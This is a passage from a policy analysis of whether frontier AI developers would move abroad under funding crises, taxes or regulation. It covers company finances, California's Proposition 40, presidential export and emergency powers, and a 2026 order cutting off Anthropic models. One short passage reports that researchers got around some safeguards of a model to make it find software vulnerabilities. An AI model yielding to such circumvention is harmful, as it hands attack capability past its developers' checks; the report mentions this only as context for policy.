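| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Without outside money, OpenAI would have to cut about half of its spending and Anthropic about 3%. The 3% overstates Anthropic's need for cash, because its costs include a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. This pay uses no cash as long as employees want the shares, but if the valuation collapsed, OpenAI might have to replace some of it with cash or lose people.

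The percentages are also rough because the two companies have calculated revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. A developer that counts sales through a cloud partner in full reports higher revenue and costs than one that counts only its own share, so the same dollar loss looks smaller as a percentage. Adjusting for this would not come close to eliminating the gap between the two companies.

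Anthropic is more vulnerable to losing customers than to losing investors. If its revenue fell by 30% and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $5.7 billion a quarter, nearly a third of its spending. A withdrawal of funding could also reduce its revenue, since some of the businesses that buy AI are startups that depend on venture capital.

OpenAI gets most of its outside money from a few large companies. Amazon committed $50 billion in early 2026, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). These commitments made up most of OpenAI's record $122 billion round, completed in March. In late 2025, Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes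 In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. State money from the Gulf is a smaller but growing source. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's November round, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), and the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February.

That November round was itself a small withdrawal of funding. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion but lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more doubtful. By the middle of the month it had raised $15 billion, enough to cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic went public the same month, which gave it access to many more investors but also made its cost of capital depend on stock market sentiment.

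Lenders have become important because developers now commit to buying compute years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, with payments running to 2045. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The next year's payments are about as large as a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue stopped, the cash would cover less than two years of payments at $70 billion a year, with nothing left for other expenses. Anthropic can therefore survive a short freeze in funding quite easily. A long slump in demand would be far more dangerous, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could lead to defaults, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts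 Doomsday*.

Some suppliers lend their customers the money to pay them. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover lease payments to the chip company Broadcom with up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which is when it would need the money most, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

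The Bank of England had arrangements of this kind in mind on 26 November 2026, when it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. It also said that the damage to other markets had so far been limited. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year, about 40% of their projected capital spending. This was roughly what the Bank had expected. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had cited industry estimates of over $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, with about half coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt.

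### What would happen to a failed developer

If a downturn kept a large American developer from raising money and also cost it customers, the developer would probably cut training first. In the first half of 2026, according to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. A developer could stop work on future models and keep selling its current ones until customers found something better. Frontier development could therefore shrink a great deal before any company went bankrupt.

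Contracts would limit the savings. Anthropic is due to pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report on its draft prospectus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The three suppliers could insist on payment, but they might prefer later payment or a larger stake to losing the customer.

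If talks failed, the cloud company that owns the rented chips would keep them and look for another tenant. It would have many to choose from. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Chips have already passed to a new user without a bankruptcy and without being moved. xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models and then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic.

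A withdrawal of funding would also involve lenders when the chips are leased. In October 2026 three American banks and the investment company Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Google or one of its cloud customers might well buy the equipment, because the chips use Google's TPU design and fewer companies can use them than can use Nvidia's.

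It is harder to predict who would get the weights. They are company property, so outside bankruptcy the owners would decide, probably by selling the whole company. Amazon and Google could not use their shares to force a sale of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners hold mostly non-voting stock, while the founders have 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. In bankruptcy, creditors would have more say and would want the highest price. The weights would lose value quickly as other developers released better models.

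Staff could leave before any of this was settled. Google and Meta would hire many of them, since both can pay for research out of other businesses. Foreign researchers would be under more pressure, because someone in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new employer, change status or leave the country. If a downturn made every developer stop hiring at once, many of them could therefore move abroad, even if the chips and weights stayed. Waldinger found that the loss of people did the lasting damage to German science.

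If funding were withdrawn, the chips would probably end up with the hyperscalers, which already own most of them, and stay under the same law. It is more doubtful that the hyperscalers would take over everything else, because a shock that ruined OpenAI would hurt them too. Their financial exposure has grown to more than $4 trillion, and the Bank of England thinks their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments could come under strain if expected AI revenue fell, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. A hyperscaler in that position might use the chips for advertising and ordinary cloud services and have little interest in paying for another frontier laboratory. In that case, the assets would stay in the United States, but frontier AI would shrink.

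Gulf funds are the most plausible foreign buyers. Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over $1 trillion, which could cover losses of about $44 billion a year, OpenAI's current scale, for a long time, but could replace the hyperscalers' combined spending for at most a year or two. After the dot-com crash, a Singaporean state-owned company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing, a bankrupt undersea cable operator, for $250 million. Its original partner in the bid, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, withdrew after American security officials objected. Washington could presumably block the sale of a frontier developer too, but might be reluctant to if no American buyer came forward.

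If Amazon or Microsoft bought a San Francisco developer, the developer would remain under American law but not necessarily Californian law, because its new owner would be in Washington State. California would keep jurisdiction only if the staff stayed in California or the rule covered sales to Californians.

Even if no developer moved, a crash could spread capability. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, but a glut of abandoned capacity would push it back down. Universities, small companies and foreign developers could then afford training runs they can't afford today, so more places would be able to work just behind a smaller frontier.

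### If Chinese funding held up

A downturn would be more likely to change which country leads if Chinese developers were less exposed to it, and some probably are. Alibaba can fund its models from its online shopping and cloud businesses, and government funds support other developers. A state that sees AI as a strategic industry may keep paying when private investors would stop.

But Chinese developers also need private investors. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund initially financed from its profits, was close to raising $12 billion in October 2026, according to Nairametrics. State support isn't guaranteed either, since it was a public body that withdrew funding from British AI in 1973.

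The strongest limit on Chinese developers is the supply of advanced chips. An American crash would not remove that limit directly, but it might do so indirectly. Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to press for permission to sell them to China, and cloud companies outside the United States would have idle machines to rent out. If American developers also cut their training for a year or two, a Chinese developer could take the lead through displacement, without any company moving.

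## Whether taxes and regulation make developers move

If a developer can escape a tax or a strict law by leaving, that tax or law gives it more reason to move than a worldwide shortage of money does. Several famous companies and billionaires have left California in recent years, some of them over taxes or state laws, but the AI research has so far stayed there.

### What has to move

For frontier AI, relocation means moving research or training runs, but news reports use the word more loosely. A company can "leave California" by changing its registered office, which takes a shareholder vote and some paperwork, or its headquarters, which may involve moving only the executives. Its owners can also leave without the company. Each of these moves puts something different outside the legislature's power to tax or regulate.

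| Part of the company | Example of a move or a split | What the old jurisdiction may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Registered office | SpaceX, from Delaware to Texas in 2024 | Authority over shareholder lawsuits and directors' duties |
| Headquarters | Tesla, from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021 | Some jobs, and rules that cover only companies based there |
| Owners' homes | Google co-founder Larry Page, from California to Florida in 2025 | Taxes on residents |
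| Researchers | Manus, from China to Singapore in 2025 | Authority over the research |
| Training runs | Grok, trained in Tennessee by a team based mostly in California | Authority over the training |

Only the last two rows concern frontier AI work, and Manus is not a frontier developer because it builds AI agents on other companies' models.

### Elon Musk's moves to Texas

Elon Musk's companies show that a headquarters can move to another state while engineering stays behind. Musk moved Tesla's headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in December 2021, after a quarrel with a California county that had closed its factory during the pandemic. Just over a year later, Tesla opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would also move their headquarters to Texas. His stated reason was a new California law that stops school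 districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a change in a child's gender identity. That law cost his companies nothing, so the announcement is weak evidence that costs make companies move, though it suggests that an owner's politics can.

His AI company, xAI, merged with SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Its parent, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation registered in Austin, with its main offices at Starbase, on the Gulf coast, according to the company's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). But the AI business has its own headquarters on Page Mill Road in Palo Alto, where protesters gathered in October 2026, as Liu and Lindberg (2026) report in *“SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go” Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters*.

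The evidence for where the researchers work is weaker. Komo, a business directory and not a very strong source, lists Palo Alto as the main research hub and reports that the company took about 100,000 more square feet there in early 2026. Sumrall reports in *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI expands to Bellevue with new office lease* that xAI leased another 25,000 square feet for highly paid staff in Bellevue, near Seattle. Microsoft and Amazon employ many engineers in that area. If SpaceXAI is counted where its researchers work rather than where it has its registered office, the Bay Area has five of the leading American developers instead of four.

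xAI trains its models outside California and Texas. It built its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and planned an expansion worth over $20 billion just across the state line in Mississippi (Arroyo 2026, *Elon Musk restructures xAI's teams following co-founders' departure*). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a stock market filing, states that the first Colossus cluster was running after 122 days and the first at Colossus II after 91, while a 100-megawatt data center on an empty site usually takes about two years. xAI was faster because it reused industrial buildings and generated much of its own power. A developer with enough chips could therefore start training in a new place within months, if it found a suitable building and a government that would let it run gas turbines.

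### California's Proposition 40

A California ballot measure that never became law is the closest thing to a test of whether a tax drives out the people behind AI. In October 2025 a health care workers' union filed an initiative for a one-time 5% tax on the state's billionaires, which it hoped would raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. The initiative reached the November 2026 ballot as Proposition 40.

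Under the tax described in *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026), anyone with taxable wealth of $1.1 billion or more would have owed 5% of all of it, payable over five years, with a lower rate between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. The tax excluded directly owned real estate and most pension assets. It covered anyone who was a California resident on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so that billionaires couldn't avoid it by waiting for the result and then leaving. The final text appeared on November 26, 2025, which gave them about five weeks to move before the residency date. The California Budget & Policy Center thought opponents would probably challenge the retroactive residency date in court.

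A few left in time, or tried to. *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis 2026) lists six of the state's 214 billionaires: Page, his Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, the car loan magnate Don Hankey, the former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick, and the film director Steven Spielberg. Spielberg's representative said he had long planned to move closer to his family. Joshua Rauh, a Stanford economist who opposed the tax, adds the investor David Sacks, whose firm Craft Ventures moved to Austin.

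Six people are about 3% of the state's billionaires, but they owned a far larger share of billionaire wealth. According to CBS News, Rauh's Stanford study found that departures removed about $540 billion, or 30%, of Californian billionaire wealth from possible taxation. The study concluded that the tax might raise only about $30 billion. By Munis's figures, Page and Brin would have owed about $25 billion of the $27 billion that the departures put at risk, so the estimate depends mostly on where they live.

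It is unclear whether Brin really left. He moved to the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe but still often commutes to Silicon Valley, according to WUWM's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026). Boll and colleagues think he was very likely still a California resident for tax purposes, because his main occupation was at Google's parent company. Rauh thinks Brin's advisers will have made sure he qualified as a Nevada resident. Boll and colleagues count only Page, Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick as having plausibly escaped the tax, which would lower their revenue estimate from $104 billion to $89 billion. Both sides had taken a position before the vote, and Saez had advised on the design of the tax.

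The economists also disagreed about whether the tax would happen only once. Boll and colleagues argue that a one-time tax gives nobody a reason to stay away for good, so those who left would return or new fortunes would replace theirs. In *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, a summary of the Stanford analysis, Liberty Lens replies that the measure would have permanently lifted a cap in the state constitution, making it easy for voters to tax wealth again. This seems right as far as it goes, since a billionaire deciding where to live cares about all future taxes, not only the first. A developer would probably judge an AI law the same way, by both its cost and the laws likely to follow it.

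More billionaires might have left with more notice. Boll and colleagues cite research by the economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, which found that state estate taxes, averaging 8.25% for billionaires, reduced the number of billionaires who died in the state by 35%. In proportion, a 5% tax would reduce the number by about 21%. But people can plan for an estate tax over decades, and retired billionaires can move more easily than those who still run a company.

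Supporters of the tax pointed to the venture funding coming into California. Six Nobel laureates in economics, including Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, endorsed the tax in an open letter (Common Dreams, *Nobel-Winning Economists Say California Billionaire Tax Could Be ‘Turning Point’*). According to Random Lengths News' *Taxing Billionaires To Fund Healthcare And Restore (Some) Fairness* (2026), they wrote that the state had drawn 80% of new American venture funding in 2026, after the tax was announced, compared with about 50% before 2025. In the underlying series, from Boll and colleagues, California's share averaged 47.7% from 2006 to 2024, then rose to 60.3% in 2025 and 81.6% in the first half of 2026.

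These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A few AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of the rise, and investors would have backed them almost anywhere. The residency date had also passed, so a founder who raised money in spring 2026 couldn't have avoided the tax by moving. The figures do count against the narrower fear that founders would put off raising money because the tax would have valued private companies partly by their latest funding rounds. Anthropic went ahead with a round that valued it at $965 billion in May, up from $380 billion in February, even though a hypothetical founder with a 2% stake would have owed almost $600 million more in tax at the higher value.

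Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% after its wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. WFTV reports that voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans retroactive taxes and new taxes on financial assets, and which only another public vote can undo. The people who left were therefore responding to the prospect of a tax. If Boll and colleagues are right about expectations, some of them should now return, although the union has promised to try again in 2028.

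No frontier developer appears to have moved its research because of the tax. Google's founders changed their addresses, but the company's laboratories stayed where they were. Mark Zuckerberg bought property in Florida but continued to run Meta from Silicon Valley. In January 2026, the month of the tax's residency date, Anthropic leased an entire building in San Francisco for a new headquarters, and it later added three floors across the street, according to CoStar News. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and one of the richest people the tax would have covered, had no objection to it.

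But a developer had almost nothing to gain from leaving. The tax depended on where a person lived, so moving Google to Nevada would have saved Page and Brin nothing unless they moved too. California's existing corporate tax wouldn't have been a reason to leave either, because it depends on how much a company sells to Californians, not on where its offices are. Proposition 40 is therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a rule on its own work, though it does show how owners respond to a tax on owners.

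A tax could also have a slower effect. Moretti told Bloomberg that even a one-time tax would make billionaires less likely to bring companies to California in the future, as quoted in The San Francisco Standard's *If you’re reading this and you’re a California billionaire, hide your wallet* (2025). If he is right, founders in the 2030s would start laboratories in Austin or Miami instead of California, and nobody can measure that loss yet.

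### Britain's offer to Anthropic

In early 2026 a dispute with the American government gave Anthropic a reason to consider leaving the United States, and another government tried to take advantage of it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and refused new terms allowing "all lawful" uses of its models, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On March 4 the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk, under a law meant for foreign threats. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this unprecedented for an American company. A judge later temporarily blocked the designation.

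British officials drew up proposals for Anthropic that ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, with shares trading in both London and New York. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to invite the company to the city. Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic* reports that Anthropic already had around 200 employees in Britain, about 60 of them researchers.

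Anthropic kept its headquarters in San Francisco but announced new office space in London for up to 800 people, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. It chose to list its shares on the American Nasdaq exchange and used an investment platform to offer some of them to British investors, as Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* reports.

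Even Anthropic's London office may have had little to do with its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause, yet it announced a London office for over 500 people a few days before Anthropic's announcement, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*. Like Anthropic, it had about 200 staff in the city. Both companies probably wanted to hire from the pool of researchers that has grown up around Google DeepMind. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic might explain why its office was the larger of the two.

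Moving to London also wouldn't have solved Anthropic's problem. The Pentagon, a customer, could refuse to buy from a British company just as easily, so in the stay-or-leave model Anthropic would have borne nearly all of the cost even after moving. The contract equaled only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the designation also threatened other sales. The government never told Anthropic to stop training models.

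### Star scientists, insulin and stem cells

Other fields have better data on whether researchers and companies move. The most relevant study on taxes is Moretti and Wilson's *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017). It tracked moves from the late 1970s to 2010 by star scientists, defined as the top 5% of American inventors by recent patents. The study compared flows between pairs of states before and after one of them changed its taxes, and estimated a long-run elasticity of 1.8 with respect to after-tax income. This means that if after-tax income in one state fell by 1% relative to another, about 1.8% fewer star scientists would move to it from the other state each year.

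Taxes do make star scientists move, but slowly. Suppose that 100 of them moved from New York to California each year and 100 moved the other way. If California raised taxes enough to cut after-tax income by 1%, about 98 would arrive and 102 would leave, a net loss of four people a year. The elasticity for corporate taxes was similar, but they affected scientists who worked for companies and not those at universities, as one would expect if companies were choosing where to put their laboratories.

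Washington State may soon provide a closer test for AI. The state is home to Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI's new office, and previously had no general income tax. In November 2026 its voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. A researcher earning $3 million would pay $198,000, about a tenth of their income after federal tax. Moretti and Wilson's elasticity would imply nearly a fifth fewer arrivals, although this extrapolates far beyond the small tax changes on which the estimate is based.

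Taxes make work more expensive, but the German chemical company Hoechst faced something closer to a ban. In 1984 it applied to make human insulin with genetically engineered bacteria at its main site in Frankfurt. Its American competitor Eli Lilly had been selling such insulin since 1982. Local opponents went to court, and in November 1989 the highest administrative court of the state of Hesse stopped the project, ruling that no German law expressly allowed industrial genetic engineering. Parliament passed such a law the following year, but the plant didn't start production until 1998.

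For most of those 14 years the rule caused delay and uncertainty, and for several months it prohibited the work. Hoechst stayed and fell behind, so this was displacement rather than relocation. New investment was more mobile. The chemical company BASF put a biotechnology research center in Massachusetts, and Bayer chose Berkeley, California, to make a genetically engineered clotting factor, though access to American scientists also attracted both companies. Frankfurt later recovered as a place to make insulin. The French company Sanofi, which took over the site, announced in 2024 that it would spend €1.3 billion on a new insulin plant there.

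The American limits on stem cell research affected researchers more directly. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, of which only about 20 proved usable. Scientists could still legally work on new lines with private or state money. One prominent researcher, Roger Pedersen, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, but he had announced his move a few weeks before the policy, when its content was still uncertain.

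*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared American stem cell publications with the number expected from earlier trends and related fields, and found a shortfall of 35 to 40%. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the recovery came from elite universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. In 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for the research that the federal government wouldn't fund. A rule that took away the main source of money for part of a field therefore set the country back a couple of years, but it didn't cause a lasting exodus, because other money was available at home.

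### Costs and bans

When a rule raises a company's costs, the company still has a reason to stay, because it can pay them and keep its staff, its suppliers and its location near other companies. But a ban on its main work makes being close to other companies' researchers much less valuable, and the company must move the work, give it up or break the law.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in mid-2021 is the clearest example of a ban on an industry that runs on computing power. In Bitcoin mining, machines compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April to about zero in July, and that the American share rose from 17% to 35% by the end of August. By September, roughly a fifth of the world's mining was back in China, in secret.

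AI training wouldn't move quite that fast. Miners can fly their machines to another country and run them in a shed with cheap power, whereas AI chips need elaborate buildings, cooling and networks, and many belong to a cloud company that may not want to move them. A gigawatt-scale training run would also be harder to keep secret. But the mining case suggests that a national ban on large training runs could push them abroad within a year or two, if another country had the capacity to host them and the ban didn't also cover the company's training abroad. Mining needs hardly any researchers, so it isn't evidence of whether AI researchers would move too.

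The evidence covers only fairly small costs. Star scientists responded to tax differences of a few percent of income, and Proposition 40 would have taken 1% of billionaires' wealth a year for five years, when their combined wealth had been growing by more than 30% a year. An AI safety law that cost Anthropic $100 million a year would add about 0.5% to its spending on computing for research and development, at the early 2026 rate. These cases give no reason to think a developer would move its researchers over a cost of that size. A law that doubled the cost of training would be outside the range of this evidence.

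No frontier developer has yet faced a binding ban on its main work. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that some companies warned would drive them out, never took effect and wouldn't have banned training outright. A ban would also give every developer in the jurisdiction the same reason to leave at the same time, so none would have to move alone.

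## Whether governments can stop developers from leaving

If a ban on large training runs made American developers want to leave, the federal government might stop them. If it can, a national rule is much harder to evade than the flight of Bitcoin miners from China suggests, because a company that can't leave has to obey the rule, fight it in court or give up the work.

A detailed case for that view is Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), an essay that Anders Woodruff wrote for the AI safety nonprofit. His argument has five steps:

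1. To get free of the American government, a company has to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad.
2. The president can block the chips and the money without asking Congress.
3. The company can't move in secret.
4. A company that leaves its American assets behind loses its place at the frontier.
5. The president would want to stop it, and Congress and the public would mostly agree.

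### What counts as leaving

Woodruff sets a demanding standard for leaving. If Anthropic moved its head office and researchers to Toronto but kept renting machines in Indiana from Amazon, he wouldn't count it as having left the United States, because the American government could still order Amazon to cut it off. Some readers objected that developers would leave in exactly this way, since most already rent their data centers.

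Woodruff is right that such a company would still be within the government's power, but it might be outside a particular rule. A law that covered only companies with American headquarters would stop applying to Anthropic as soon as it moved its headquarters to Toronto, and the government would need a second measure, aimed at Amazon, to regulate it again. To escape a rule, a developer only has to break the link on which that rule depends, which can be much easier than escaping the US government's power altogether.

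### The president's powers over chips and money

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations already cover advanced AI chips, and the president can have other goods, software and technology added to the list. Taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if its owner keeps it, so a developer could not ship its own machines to a new site in Norway without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the chips they use, so they could not move them even with a license.

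Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then freeze property and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A developer moving to Abu Dhabi would have to lease offices, open bank accounts and probably sell shares there, and the president could forbid all of it. Willful violations of either law carry up to 20 years in prison. Woodruff contrasts these powers with nationalization, for which a president would need Congress.

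The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) only against a threat from abroad, but the company trying to leave would be American. Woodruff expects courts to accept that frontier AI outside American control is a foreign threat, since they have read this requirement broadly before. He also thinks the courts' rejection of President Trump's IEEPA tariffs doesn't matter here, because tariffs are taxes and blocking a departure is a prohibition. This seems right, as the act expressly lets the president prohibit transactions.

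The powers are weaker over model weights. Woodruff writes that moving intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but critics doubt that any standing export control covers weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped that rule in May. IEEPA isn't a sure substitute, because the Berman Amendment prevents the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which might include an AI model.

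### Moving in secret

A developer could not move a whole company in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it, and any bank, cloud company or shipping firm that helped would risk prosecution. Woodruff notes that smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need millions.

Weights are much easier to move unnoticed. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. Developers also have ordinary reasons to keep copies abroad, such as serving European and Asian customers quickly. Woodruff argues that if a highly capable model appeared in another country without a long training run, this would reveal the transfer, and the government could then arrest the company's leaders. The threat of arrest would deter a company if a control was already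 in force, but if the copy had left legally beforehand, there might be nothing to prosecute.

### What a company would lose

A company that escaped with its weights and some of its staff would still need somewhere to train the next model. Woodruff expects it to lose its American data centers, investors and banks, along with every foreign bank that wants to keep doing business in the United States. It would have trouble paying salaries, let alone buying chips.

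Blocking the export of existing chips wouldn't hold a company back for long, because the world's stock is growing so fast. Some critics point out that within a few years it will matter far more where manufacturers send new chips, and that most of the manufacturing takes place outside the United States. But the US government could also put pressure on the manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software. A developer cut off from them would have to find another supply chain, and the main alternative, Huawei, produces far too little to replace Nvidia.

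In the stay-or-leave model, these measures raise M, the one-off cost of moving. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion for computing, even if it doesn't use it. Suppose the government barred Anthropic from those machines after a move and the suppliers still insisted on payment. With M at $252 billion and a discount rate of 10%, leaving would pay only if a rule's yearly cost to the company exceeded the yearly advantage of staying by over $25 billion. The real threshold could be lower, because the payments fall due over many years and a court might excuse a customer that the government had shut out. It is still far above the cost of any AI law so far.

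Staff are the hardest asset for the US government to keep in the country. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel, and a researcher can resign and take a job in Paris. Mistral, a French developer whose founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, hires from American laboratories without much objection from the government. Woodruff accepts this but argues that people who leave can't take enough money, chips or intellectual property to keep a lead, and that the government would respond to a mass departure even though it tolerates a gradual one. Mistral's record supports him so far, since it isn't among the leading developers, but a slow loss of researchers could still do lasting damage.

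### Whether a president would use these powers

Woodruff compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. He expects weeks of front-page coverage and strong pressure on the president to act. Both parties have treated AI as a national security matter. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration had tried to make companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

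However, the US government has allowed sales of advanced chips to China and helped arrange enormous data centers in the Gulf, so it might give way to commercial pressure again. Woodruff considers the chip sales weak evidence that the government would let a developer leave, for three reasons. The sales earn money for American companies, officials can defend them as a way to make other countries rely on American technology, and a later president can stop them, whereas a company that has left is much harder to bring back.

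The last reason is the most convincing, but it applies less well to the Gulf data centers, which a president also can't bring back once they are built. American companies will run much of the capacity, so the data centers aren't departures, but they would give a departing developer somewhere to go.

Woodruff also expects the government to block moves to friendly countries, perhaps by prosecuting executives and cutting off cloud services instead of punishing the ally. He points out that the government has threatened allies over chip exports to China and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. But a gradual move is harder to stop than he suggests, because no single expansion abroad looks like a departure. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced large expansions in London in 2026.

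All these powers belong to the president, who might have opposed the law that a company is trying to escape. Such a president would probably still keep the company in the country but enforce the law weakly, so preventing relocation would do little to make the law effective.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models, which closes part of the gap in controls on model weights. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the system that has developed since as de facto licensing. It began on June 2 with an executive order that asked developers to show the government their most advanced models before release but explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

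A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyberdefense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ordering it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

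On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, giving GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and waiting for approval before a general launch.

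The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license and takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Even if a developer can currently send its weights abroad without a license, officials may therefore be able to require one as soon as they learn of the plan.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated remote access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority.

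But these doubts would do little to help a departing developer, because they mostly concern people who send questions to a model and never see its weights. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights most cleanly, because they are the technology itself. Still, one of the June order's two legal grounds would be hard to reuse against a move to, say, Canada, because it concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The other ground, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, would fit much better.

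*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the quick reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests support the point about availability, since several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. But the reversal is weaker evidence about a ban on leaving. The June order took a product away from its users and income away from Anthropic every day it lasted. An order to keep weights in the country would take nothing away from users and could stay in force for years.

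A control on weights would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents unless the government exempted them. Rozenshtein warns that this would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit abroad. A measure meant to keep companies in the country could therefore drive away some of the researchers who make those companies valuable.

### Manus

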